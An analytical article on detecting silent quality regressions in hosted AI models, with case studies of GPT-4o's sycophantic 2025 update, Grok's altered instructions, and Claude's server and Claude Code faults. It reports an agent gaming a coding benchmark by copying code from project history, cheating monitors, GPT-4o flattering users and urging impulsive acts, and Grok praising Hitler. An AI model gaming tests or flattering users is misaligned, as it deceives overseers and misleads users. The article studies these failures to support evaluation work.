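These results come from models that companies have since replaced, so their flip rates are a poor guide to an update in 2026. Research on regression testing has since turned to agents. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines a regression as a statistically significant fall in an agent's quality, so a test needs many runs instead of one. It opens with a support agent that routes 93% of tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday after a silent update. The paper calls this the daily reality of engineering teams but gives no source for the figures. Under the sample-size formula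 used earlier for failure rates, detecting a fall that large would take about 44 tickets per version, while detecting a fall from 93% to 90% would take about 1,350. Running that many is expensive when each run involves a long series of tool calls.

Testers can also check for properties that every acceptable output must have. A tester may not know the ideal reply to a complaint, but can check that an agent never refunds more than the customer paid. Metamorphic testing compares the outputs for related inputs. For example, listing the items in an order differently should not change the total. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* recommends both methods as foundations, and finds that no comprehensive framework yet handles randomness across an agent's prompts, models, tools, memory and surroundings. *CASPER* (2026) builds on the proposal of Ma and colleagues by automating the search for slices.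 It looks for groups of related cases on which a model does uniformly well or uniformly badly, because an average over a mixed group can hide a change.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen test suite for software in regulated industries, built from core workflows and past failures. The suite runs automatically whenever the company changes its model version, its prompts or the documents the model draws on, and it checks for problems such as new factual errors and weaker refusals rather than changed wording. A silent update would not trigger it, because the customer doesn't know about the change. The framework also includes periodic comparisons, which matter more than the automatic runs for a customer of a hosted model.

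### Looking for changes that nobody listed

All such suites can only catch failures that someone anticipated. A suite built from past failures has no tests for new kinds of failure, and one built from core workflows leaves out model behaviours that users rely on but have never mentioned. Even OpenAI and Anthropic, which have far more resources for testing than most of their customers, have both released updates with faults that their own tests missed. An alternative is to compare outputs from the old and new versions, then decide which differences matter.

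In *Model ChangeLists*, Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues (2024) studied six updates to commercial services by comparing the old and new versions' errors on the same labelled examples. Three of the services named the objects in photographs, and three were language models that answered questions. Software turned each example into a list of numbers, placing similar examples close together, and then looked for clusters in which the two versions' errors differed. A language model suggested descriptions of each cluster, such as "beds in hotel rooms".

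The researchers found 63 cases in which a photograph service had become significantly worse on a slice, and in 52 of them accuracy fell by more than five points. Google's service had improved on average between November 2020 and February 2022, but its accuracy at detecting stop signs fell by over 60 points. Its accuracy at tagging people fell by 40.9 points when they were playing baseball and by 17.7 points in black-and-white photographs, which would matter to a newspaper searching its archive. A tester would be unlikely to think of the baseball case in advance.

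The evidence for language models is weaker. The researchers had 4,470 questions, compared with nearly 1.6 million pairs of images and labels, and none of the 11 declines they found on slices of questions was statistically significant. Even so, after OpenAI's update the score improved on 21.2% of the questions and got worse on 14%.

People still have to supply the correct answers, because the method cannot tell an improvement from a decline without them. They also have to label examples from inside and outside a cluster to check that it matches its description, because a cluster called "historic photos" may leave out many historic photos. The slices accounted for only 5% to 17% of the variation in how the photograph updates affected individual examples, so a user who finds nothing alarming on the list cannot conclude that the update is safe.

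Hodoscope, a tool for examining agents, needs no correct answers. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, compare what agents do, action by action. A language model summarises each action in general terms, such as "run the test suite", so that the same step in two different projects looks alike. The software then places the summaries on a two-dimensional map according to their meaning, and calculates for each group of agents how densely its actions fill each part of the map. With two groups, the quantity of interest at a point $p$ is

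$$\Delta(p) = \hat f_{1}(p) - \hat f_{2}(p)$$

where $\hat f_1$ and $\hat f_2$ are the two densities. A high value marks something that the first group does much more often than the second. A person then reads a few of the actions there and decides whether they are a problem.

Commit0 tests whether agents can rewrite code that has been removed from a software library. On this test, the map showed an unusual cluster of actions by MiniMax-M2.5, which had been copying the original code from the project's stored history. After the maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

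The researchers also measured how far down Hodoscope's suggested reading order the first clear case of misbehaviour appeared. On three datasets it was among the first four actions on average, and reading in random order would have taken 6 to 23 times as long. Fixed rules decided what counted as misbehaviour, so these figures measure how soon a reader would see a bad action, not whether they would recognise it. Recognising it can be harder. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent reading a project's history to find the answer to a similar test, the model called this "a routine investigation step" until they gave it a report explaining the exploit.

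Zhong and colleagues compared different models, and the same model on different tasks, but did not try the tool on a silent update. It could naturally be extended to one by comparing an agent's actions before and after a suspected change. The agent would have to do the same tasks both times, to rule out drift in the inputs. A very rare behaviour might not form a visible cluster, and a fault in both versions would not stand out. Many of the differences would also be harmless, such as a new preference for one way of debugging over another.

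A bad pattern that a reader has identified can become a test for later versions. Zhong and colleagues added six examples found with Hodoscope to the instructions of language models that monitor for cheating. The ROC AUC of GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.619 to 0.684, but that of the much stronger GPT-5.4-mini fell from 0.967 to 0.926. The researchers suspect that the examples made the stronger model focus on the kinds of cheating they described, at the expense of its own broader judgement.

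## GPT-4o and Grok in 2025: updates that the public noticed first

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, based on its own tests, and within days users were complaining that ChatGPT had begun to flatter them. In the same year xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reversed changes to the instructions of Grok, its chatbot on the social network X, three times after users pointed out the results. Both products kept their names and interfaces. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company did not proactively announce its update because it expected the difference to be fairly subtle.

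### How the training rewarded flattery

After pre-training, OpenAI fine-tunes a model on examples of good replies and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals include whether a reply is correct and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes, including fresher data and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

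OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight $w$ and the primary signal has weight $1-w$, the total rewards are

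$$R_{\text{candid}} = 0.8 - 0.3w \qquad R_{\text{flattering}} = 0.6 + 0.3w$$

The flattering reply scores higher once $w$ exceeds one third. Raising $w$ from 0 to 0.2 leaves the candid reply ahead, by 0.74 to 0.66. A second increase of the same size puts the flattering reply ahead, by 0.72 to 0.68. Someone who tested each increase separately would find no problem. OpenAI suspects something similar happened, since each of its changes had looked beneficial individually.

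### What the checks before release showed

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on stored sets of prompts, cover mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process. A basic test for sycophancy would not have been hard to write. A tester could submit the same essay twice, once as the proud author and once as a reader who dislikes it, and check whether the model's verdict changes to match the user's opinion.

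The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly dealt with harm by malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch a model that was too agreeable to well-meaning users.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which one group of users gets the new version while another keeps the old one. If users are assigned at random, a difference between the groups should come from the update. The company compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

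An A/B test on a service of this size can detect very small changes. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and 0.02% of them is 100,000 people. With 100,000 rated replies in each group, a rise in approval from 80% to 81% would be more than five times the standard error. But whether a change counts as good or bad depends on what the test measures. People often enjoy flattery, so the A/B test may well have detected the sycophancy and scored it as an improvement.

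The test was also a poor check on the training because both relied on the same kind of evidence. If a model has learned to get thumbs-up ratings, we would expect it to get more of them. The ratings also came too soon. A user who enjoys hearing that a business plan is brilliant may rate the reply highly and only find out months later that the plan wasn't. In its first post, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT evolves over time.

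Only the least formal check picked up the problem. Experienced staff talk to each model before release, and some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI maintains that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. However, according to a later New York Times investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a version known internally as "HH" won the A/B tests because users came back more often, while the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it.

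The disagreement affects the explanation of the failure. If the testers had only a vague unease, OpenAI lacked a measurement that could have made it precise. If they had named the fault, the company already had the information and gave more weight to the favourable numbers. OpenAI concedes that it was wrong to release the update.

The problem may have begun before the April update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) dates one of the first signs to March, when chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who had been having incredible conversations with ChatGPT. If so, comparing the new version with the old one would show only what the update added to the problem.

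### Rollback and promises

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It monitored early usage and users' feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the model's flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Someone who saved replies on Saturday, early Monday and Wednesday would therefore have sampled three different systems, all called GPT-4o.

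OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to block releases over behavioural problems, including problems with personality, even when A/B tests look good. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT, along with their known limitations. These announcements are probably the most useful of the measures to outside observers, who can compare replies from before and after an update if they know its date.

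### Three changes to Grok's instructions

X users can question Grok publicly by tagging it in a post, and it replies publicly. In February 2025, some users asked it who spread the most misinformation and told it to show its reasoning. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that they found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone. He also said that xAI reversed it as soon as people pointed it out, and that Musk was not involved (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

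Users noticed this change mainly because they could see the instruction. An answer that leaves out two names looks much like any other, so users would have struggled to tell the omission from random variation.

According to xAI, someone made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. That day, Grok answered questions about baseball, video games and a streaming service by bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that a South African court and experts have rejected. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photograph from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got an answer about attacks on white farmers (Newsday, 2025). She concluded that someone had hard-coded the response, because chatbots' replies usually vary and these kept making nearly identical points.

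Golbeck's test is better evidence than a collection of screenshots, because she chose her question before seeing the answer, while people share the strangest replies they see. If an unchanged Grok brought up South Africa in one of every 1,000 replies to unrelated questions, her result had a probability of 0.1%. A handful of requests is enough to detect a change this large.

Late on 15 May, xAI confirmed that an employee had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in violation of company policy. Golbeck had been right that there was an instruction. She could not have learned from Grok's replies whether the employee acted alone, and the public had only xAI's word for it. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

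Events that week already showed the limits of diagnosing an AI system from outside. On 15 May Grok also questioned whether six million Jews had died in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggested this could be a side effect of the same change, but four days later xAI had still not said whether it was.

In July, xAI published its change to Grok's instructions. Over the weekend of 4 July, it had told Grok to treat subjective views from the media as biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", if they were well substantiated. By Tuesday 8 July, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) linked this behaviour to the weekend's instruction, which xAI removed that Tuesday.

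On 12 July xAI apologised and gave a different explanation. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had restored outdated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. According to xAI's statement in Gold's *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, this made Grok go along with extremist posts in a thread instead of refusing.

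Musk gave another cause in a post of 12 July, quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). He wrote that he had spent hours on the system prompt, but that there was too much "garbage" in the foundation model, the trained model underneath it.

All three explanations could be partly true, because an instruction can bring out something that a model learned in training. The timing partly supports xAI's explanation. The published lines had been in place since the weekend, but the posts that caused the outcry date from 8 July, after the code update. However, xAI withdrew the published instruction and the outdated ones at nearly the same time, so nobody outside the company could see what Grok would have done with only one or the other.

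### What a published prompt lets outsiders check

xAI's publication of Grok's system prompts helped people react quickly in July. On the morning of the 8th, about seven hours before the end of xAI's 16-hour window, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) was already connecting users' complaints to the new lines in the prompt. But those lines may not have been the cause. *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (Willison) points out that the instruction about offending people, which xAI blamed, does not appear in the history of the published prompts. xAI was updating the published prompts by hand, and Willison urged it to publish new ones automatically as they went into use.

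Outsiders therefore cannot confirm that the prompt a company publishes is complete or that its servers are using it. Asking the chatbot is an unreliable check. In May, Grok told a user quoted by SpaceDaily that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address "white genocide". This fits what xAI later admitted, but language models also generate false explanations of their own behaviour.

Outsiders can use published system prompts to test how prompt changes affect a model's answers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how the newspaper put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, with system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose under the 16 May prompt but named the left under the 6 July prompt. If the underlying model stays the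 same, a consistent difference like this must come from the prompt.

FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports the newspaper's results, in which Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third by 11 July. The overall direction is uncertain. With 41 questions, at least 21 answers moved right and about 14 moved left, and if every shift were equally likely to go either way, a split of 21 to 14 or wider would occur about 30% of the time. The pattern by subject is more informative, since the moves to the right were mainly on government and the economy and those to the left mainly on social issues. The experiment also may not have reproduced what people on X saw, because Grok there reads the surrounding posts, and xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July.

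A published prompt does not show changes in other layers. The Decoder reports that in tests in April 2025, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The outlet suspected fine-tuning or an adjustment to the output probabilities, but a change in the search results that Grok relied on could also explain it. DiResta, in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, therefore wants companies to disclose manual post-training adjustments as well as their prompts. A public prompt would have shown Sunday night's repair to GPT-4o but not the fault, which was in the weights.

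The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) covered eight developers in November 2025, of which only xAI and Anthropic shared the system prompts of their leading models. Anthropic's published prompts apply to its website and mobile apps but not its API, and they omit the descriptions of the tools that Claude can use. The European Union's code of practice for AI asks signatories to include the system prompt in a report on each model.

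### Why people noticed, and what it cost

Grok's fault in May was public within hours, while OpenAI took until the third day after the GPT-4o update's rollout began to conclude that the model was misbehaving. Grok's replies appeared on a social network where anyone could compare them, and an answer about South Africa was plainly wrong for a question about baseball. ChatGPT's flattery was harder to spot because its conversations were private and the flattery was a matter of degree. Many people also liked it, so the users it affected most may have been among the least likely to complain. To notice the change, users had to remember how ChatGPT used to talk to them.

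In both cases the public could notice the fault only after encountering it. OpenAI later wrote that it had not focused primarily on people using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, though by then many relied on it for that. During the 16 hours in July when Grok was faulty, neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust, and Turkey blocked some access to it. Many of the posts have since been deleted, so studying Grok's behaviour that day depends on copies that other people saved.

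Users of Grok have continued to find its faults in 2026. X opened an urgent investigation in March into racist posts by the chatbot, according to OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026). OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026) records that Grok produced nonsense in August, mainly for users of its Lite website, and that xAI acknowledged a temporary bug. Even people who had never used Grok could recognise this fault, because the output was gibberish.

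## Claude in 2025 and 2026: faults that the company's tests missed

In early August 2025, some users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, began to complain that its answers had got worse. Anthropic found it hard to tell these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and its evaluations did not show the problem. By late August the complaints were so frequent and persistent that the company investigated, and it found three separate faults in the systems that run the models. Something similar happened in the spring of 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The company gave its own account of the first episode in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) and of the second in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (23 April 2026). Outsiders can check only parts of these accounts.

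### Three faults on the servers

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers reach the models through Anthropic's API or cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Requests for the same model name can therefore run on quite different hardware and software, which Anthropic tries to keep equivalent.

| Fault | Began (2025) | Models | Ended |
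|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Fix deployed from 4 September, complete by 18 September |
| Corrupted tokens | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 28 August (Opus), 2 September (Sonnet) |
| Likeliest token dropped | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 4 September (Haiku), 12 September (Opus) |

The routing fault sent some short requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a coming version with a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens. Short requests got worse answers there, though Anthropic does not explain why. At first the fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spreads requests among servers, which unintentionally sent more of them to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of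 Sonnet 4 requests.

The corrupted tokens came from a misconfiguration of the TPU servers that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear. For example, a Thai greeting could appear in the middle of an English answer, or an obvious syntax error in code. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison quotes an earlier notice in which Anthropic said the trouble with Opus 4.1 lasted 56.5 hours and blamed an upgrade to the software that runs the model. Sonnet 4 had the same problem for about five days longer.

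Anthropic had already noticed dropped tokens in December 2024, in replies at temperature zero, and added a workaround. Before choosing a token, its software discards the unlikely candidates, which requires sorting probabilities that are spread over many chips. The model calculated the probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits to save time. Two steps could then produce different results for which token was most likely, and the most likely token was sometimes dropped from the candidates.

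In late August 2025 the company corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which it thought it no longer needed. But the workaround had been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the likeliest tokens. For some batch sizes and model configurations, the method returned completely wrong results, when it should only have made errors among the least likely candidates.

In Hydari and Iqbal's four-token example, if the software loses the top token at temperature 1 and rescales the rest, the probability of the second most likely token rises from 0.20 to 0.56. A reader would notice nothing where either word would do equally well, but after "two plus two is" the second most likely token is a mistake.

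This fault was very hard to reproduce. Whether it appeared depended on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic confirmed the fault on Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on Opus 3 because users' reports were consistent with it. The company never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, but removed the new code there as a precaution.

### Why the scores hardly moved

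An intermittent fault gets diluted in an average. If it affects a fraction $f$ of requests and lowers accuracy on those requests by $d$, the overall score falls by

$$D = f \times d$$

Suppose Anthropic had put 500 test questions to Sonnet 4 through the faulty router in early August, and that the model normally gets 80% right. The standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 1.8 \text{ points}$$

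About four of the 500 questions would have gone to the wrong servers. Even if all four answers had been wrong, the score could have fallen by only about 0.8 points, and by 0.64 on average, because the model would have missed some of these questions anyway. By the sample-size formula used earlier, detecting a fall of 0.64 points with 80% power would take about 62,000 questions before the fault and as many after it. If the wrong servers had only halved the accuracy, it would take about 250,000 each time.

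If every misrouted request had failed in the worst hour, the score would have dropped by about 13 points, and 500 questions would have been more than enough to detect it. But if accuracy on those requests had fallen only from 80% to 70%, the score would have dropped by 1.6 points, less than one standard error. Anthropic thinks its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Such recovery would make $d$ small on a test that scores only the final answer.

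All this assumes that the test questions pass through the router. Anthropic already ran regular evaluations, but after the incident it promised to run them continuously on its "true production systems" to catch such errors. Many of the earlier tests had therefore probably bypassed the broken part, so adding more questions to them would not have exposed the fault.

A search for unexpected characters would have detected the corrupted tokens much more reliably than a general score. If one English reply in 1,000 contains stray Thai characters, a search through 3,000 replies has a 95% chance of finding at least one, and it would almost never raise an alarm on a system without the fault. The corrupted replies could lower an accuracy score by at most 0.1 percentage points. Anthropic has since added checks for unexpected characters to its deployment process, although it knew to look for them only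 after users had seen them.

### A small fault that ruined some people's day

The routing fault harmed users very unevenly because Anthropic's routing is "sticky". Once the wrong server had answered a request, it was likely to answer the follow-ups too. If 1,000 users sent 25 requests each and 0.8% of the requests went to the wrong servers, 200 requests would be misrouted. If each request were routed independently, about 180 users would get at least one bad answer, and nearly all of them would get only one or two. If each user stayed on one server throughout, the same 200 misrouted requests would give eight users 25 bad answers in a row and the other 992 none.

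Anthropic's routing fault affected users unevenly. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message misrouted, and some had many more than others. The people who complained and those who replied that Claude was working perfectly could therefore both have been right. The rate also varied by platform. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% of requests on Vertex AI.

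Sticky routing also weakens outside monitoring. If 500 test requests in one long conversation all reach the same server, they are closer to one observation of the router than to 500. A monitor would learn more by opening many separate conversations, preferably from several accounts.

Anthropic had few ways to make sense of the contradictory complaints. Its privacy controls limit how and when engineers can see users' conversations with Claude, particularly those not submitted as feedback, so engineers couldn't look through the bad replies for a pattern. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load balancing change, because it was routine.

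### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code is a harness that runs on the user's computer, assembles requests, sends them to Anthropic's API and carries out the edits and commands that the model outputs. Between March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code that worsened Claude's work. The changes also affected two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Anthropic told users about the change in a dialog, and the release notes copied in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68* describe medium effort as "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness". Anthropic's tests had already shown slightly lower intelligence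 at medium effort, but the company judged that the time saved was worth it. Many users disagreed, but most of them never changed the setting, even after Anthropic made it more prominent.

Anthropic says it reversed this decision on 7 April, but VentureBeat found that the change made that day covered business customers and people who pay through the API or a cloud service. The release notes of 22 April, in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117*, announce the return to high effort for individual customers on Pro and Max subscriptions. These subscribers seem to have waited 15 days longer than the postmortem implies, and two days beyond the release that Anthropic says resolved all three issues.

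The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model can later take into account why it made an edit. Processing a long conversation takes a lot of computation, so Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy in a cache and delete it after a period of inactivity. Anthropic wanted Claude Code to drop the old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour and the cached copy had already been deleted. Instead, Claude Code dropped all but the latest block of reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude repeated itself and chose tools oddly. Users also reached their usage limits sooner, probably because the constant deletions stopped the servers from reusing the cache.

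The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and daily use by Anthropic's staff. A typical benchmark runs a task in a new session and then ends, so it would never leave Claude Code idle for an hour. More questions can overcome dilution, but they would not have exposed this bug unless the test included a long pause followed by a question about an earlier decision. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find, and one of them suppressed it in most sessions even when engineers tried the public version. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause, and released a fix on 10 April.

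On 16 April, with the release of Opus 4.7, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words, and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During its investigation, Anthropic removed individual lines of the prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

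The 3% drop is weaker evidence than it looks, since Anthropic did not publish the size of the test or a margin of error. If the test had 500 questions and the two runs were independent, a fall of three points would be slightly more than one standard error. Anthropic also ran several evaluations, which makes a false alarm in one of them more likely. However, the drop appeared on both models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, and removing one line took little effort, so Anthropic had good reason not to wait for better evidence.

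InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports a Reddit user's claim that the instruction was still in the prompt after 20 April and that a script to counteract it improved the results. InfoQ treats this as confirming Anthropic's diagnosis. However, the user quotes the words "short and concise", which are not in the line that Anthropic withdrew and may come from another instruction. The script also targeted five problems at once, so the improvement is weak evidence about any one of them.

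### Watching the API and missing the harness

According to Anthropic, none of the three changes affected its API. A monitor that sent the same requests to the API every hour, as Chauvin and colleagues did, would therefore have correctly reported no change, but that report would have been no use to someone working in Claude Code. The faults of 2025, by contrast, were on the servers, so a monitor of the API might have detected them.

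One outside project tests the whole product. Its founders started it because of the September 2025 postmortem, according to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. Every day they run the latest version of Claude Code on programming tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a standard test for coding agents. Using the latest version means they can detect a change in the harness, but they can't tell from a lower score alone whether the harness, the model or the servers caused the drop.

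The tracker also runs too few tasks to detect most faults quickly. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the score from one day's 50 tasks has to change by about 13.8 points to be significant at the 5% level. The threshold falls to 4.8 points with a week's 350 tasks and 2.3 points with 1,400.

A short fault may end before there are enough results to detect it. In an online discussion of a daily tracker in January 2026, Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team said that Anthropic had introduced a fault in the harness on 26 January and removed it on the 28th. Two days at 50 tasks a day give 100 results, for which the threshold is about 10 points. In the same discussion, a co-author of SWE-bench, the family of tests to which SWE-Bench-Pro belongs, recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. That would require 30 to 60 times as many runs and cost correspondingly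 more.

Users can detect changes in the harness more simply than with statistics, because Claude Code runs on their own computers and they can look at what it sends. The Claude Code changelog for 16 April does not mention the length instruction, but it lists a new setting that records every API request and reply in full. These requests included the effort level and the command to delete old reasoning, and should have included the system prompt too. Someone who saved the requests from two versions could compare them line by line and see what Anthropic had changed. However, the setting arrived too late for the first two changes, and comparing requests would not have shown whether a new line made the code worse.

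Other changes are easy to overlook even on the user's own machine. Reddit users reported that Claude Code handed tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that this was visible only in its detailed logs. One of them, quoted by InfoQ, said that a person at the keyboard notices poor work and corrects it, but in an automated pipeline it may go unnoticed until "3 tasks downstream".

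### An AMD director's session logs

The most detailed evidence from a user came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chip company AMD. On 2 April, three weeks before Anthropic's postmortem, she published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning. She argued that Claude had moved from studying code before editing it to editing straight away, and that it had been reasoning less since February. VibeCodeHQ reports that from 30 January to 12 February Claude read 6.6 files for every file it edited, and by mid-March only 2.0. TechRadar reports that a script for detecting when Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for needless permission raised no alarms in early March but later raised about ten a day.

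Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, thanked her for the analysis but disputed its main conclusion. Her report put the fall in reasoning at about 67% by late February. Cherny replied that Claude Code had begun to hide the reasoning from view, so the files on a user's computer would not contain it even though it had taken place. He suspected that this had distorted the analysis, which Claude Opus 4.6 had itself carried out and written up. He also named two real changes that could have reduced the reasoning: the medium default, and "adaptive thinking", introduced on 9 February, which lets the model decide how long to think.

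Cherny's objection does not apply to the ratio of files read to files edited, because the change in display did not hide the tool calls used to calculate it. But other changes could have affected the ratio. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, so the team must have used an older model for at least the first days of the "good" period. The team's work may also have changed. It merged 191,000 lines of code in a single weekend in the earlier period, and a project may need different amounts of reading at different stages. The analysis is therefore good evidence that Claude behaved differently on this team's work, but much weaker evidence about the cause.

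InfoQ finds that Laurenzo's symptoms "align closely" with Anthropic's three causes, but only one of them, the lower default effort, was in place by mid-March, when the ratio had already fallen to 2.0. The caching bug and the length instruction came later. None of the three had begun in February, when the decline that Laurenzo reported began. Adaptive thinking fits that date better, but the postmortem does not list it as a cause.

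An exchange on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, adds to the suspicion. A few days after her report, Cherny asked users there to submit faulty sessions as feedback, which lets Anthropic's staff read them, and to post the reference numbers. One user posted five. Cherny read the transcripts and found that every request was set to high effort, so the medium default was not the cause. On the turns where Claude had invented facts, such as a version number or a list of software packages, it had done no reasoning, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suggested switching adaptive thinking off while Anthropic investigated. One user reported a huge improvement, but the user who had sent the transcripts soon posted new failures. Because the five sessions were chosen for their faults, they can suggest a cause but can't show how common it is.

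Several people in the Hacker News discussion said they had noticed the same decline in Opus 4.6 when using it through other companies' harnesses, such as GitHub Copilot. Anthropic's three changes could not have caused that. These people were relying on memory and had just read a long complaint about Claude, so their accounts don't refute Anthropic's statement that the API was unaffected. API monitoring results from January onwards could have tested that statement, but few users had kept anything to compare. A person who claimed to have written Laurenzo's report warned on Hacker News that Claude Code deletes its session files after 20 days by default, and that anyone who had not changed this setting had only their memories to rely on.

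Other figures from those weeks are less reliable. On 12 April the operators of BridgeBench, a test of how often models make things up, announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, and took this as proof that Anthropic had weakened it. Paul Calcraft, a software and AI researcher, pointed out that the earlier run had six tasks and the later one 30. On the six tasks in both runs, he found that the score fell from 87.6% to 85.4%. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the security company TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, but gives no method for the calculation. It also cites tests by Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52% of tasks. This is not evidence of a recent decline, because the much older Opus 4.1 did so in 51%.

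### Promises after each postmortem

Until 23 April, Anthropic mostly defended its changes. On 11 April Shihipar denied that the company degrades its models to cope with demand, and said it had found no evidence for the strongest claims. When Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) appeared on 16 April, Anthropic was still referring journalists to a post about the effort setting, and users' rising standards were still being offered as one explanation. Anthropic had fixed the caching bug by then. After the postmortem, Willison concluded in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) that the complaints were "grounded in real problems". Rajesh Jethwa, a technology executive quoted by LeadDev, welcomed the postmortem but noted that it came about seven weeks after the first change.

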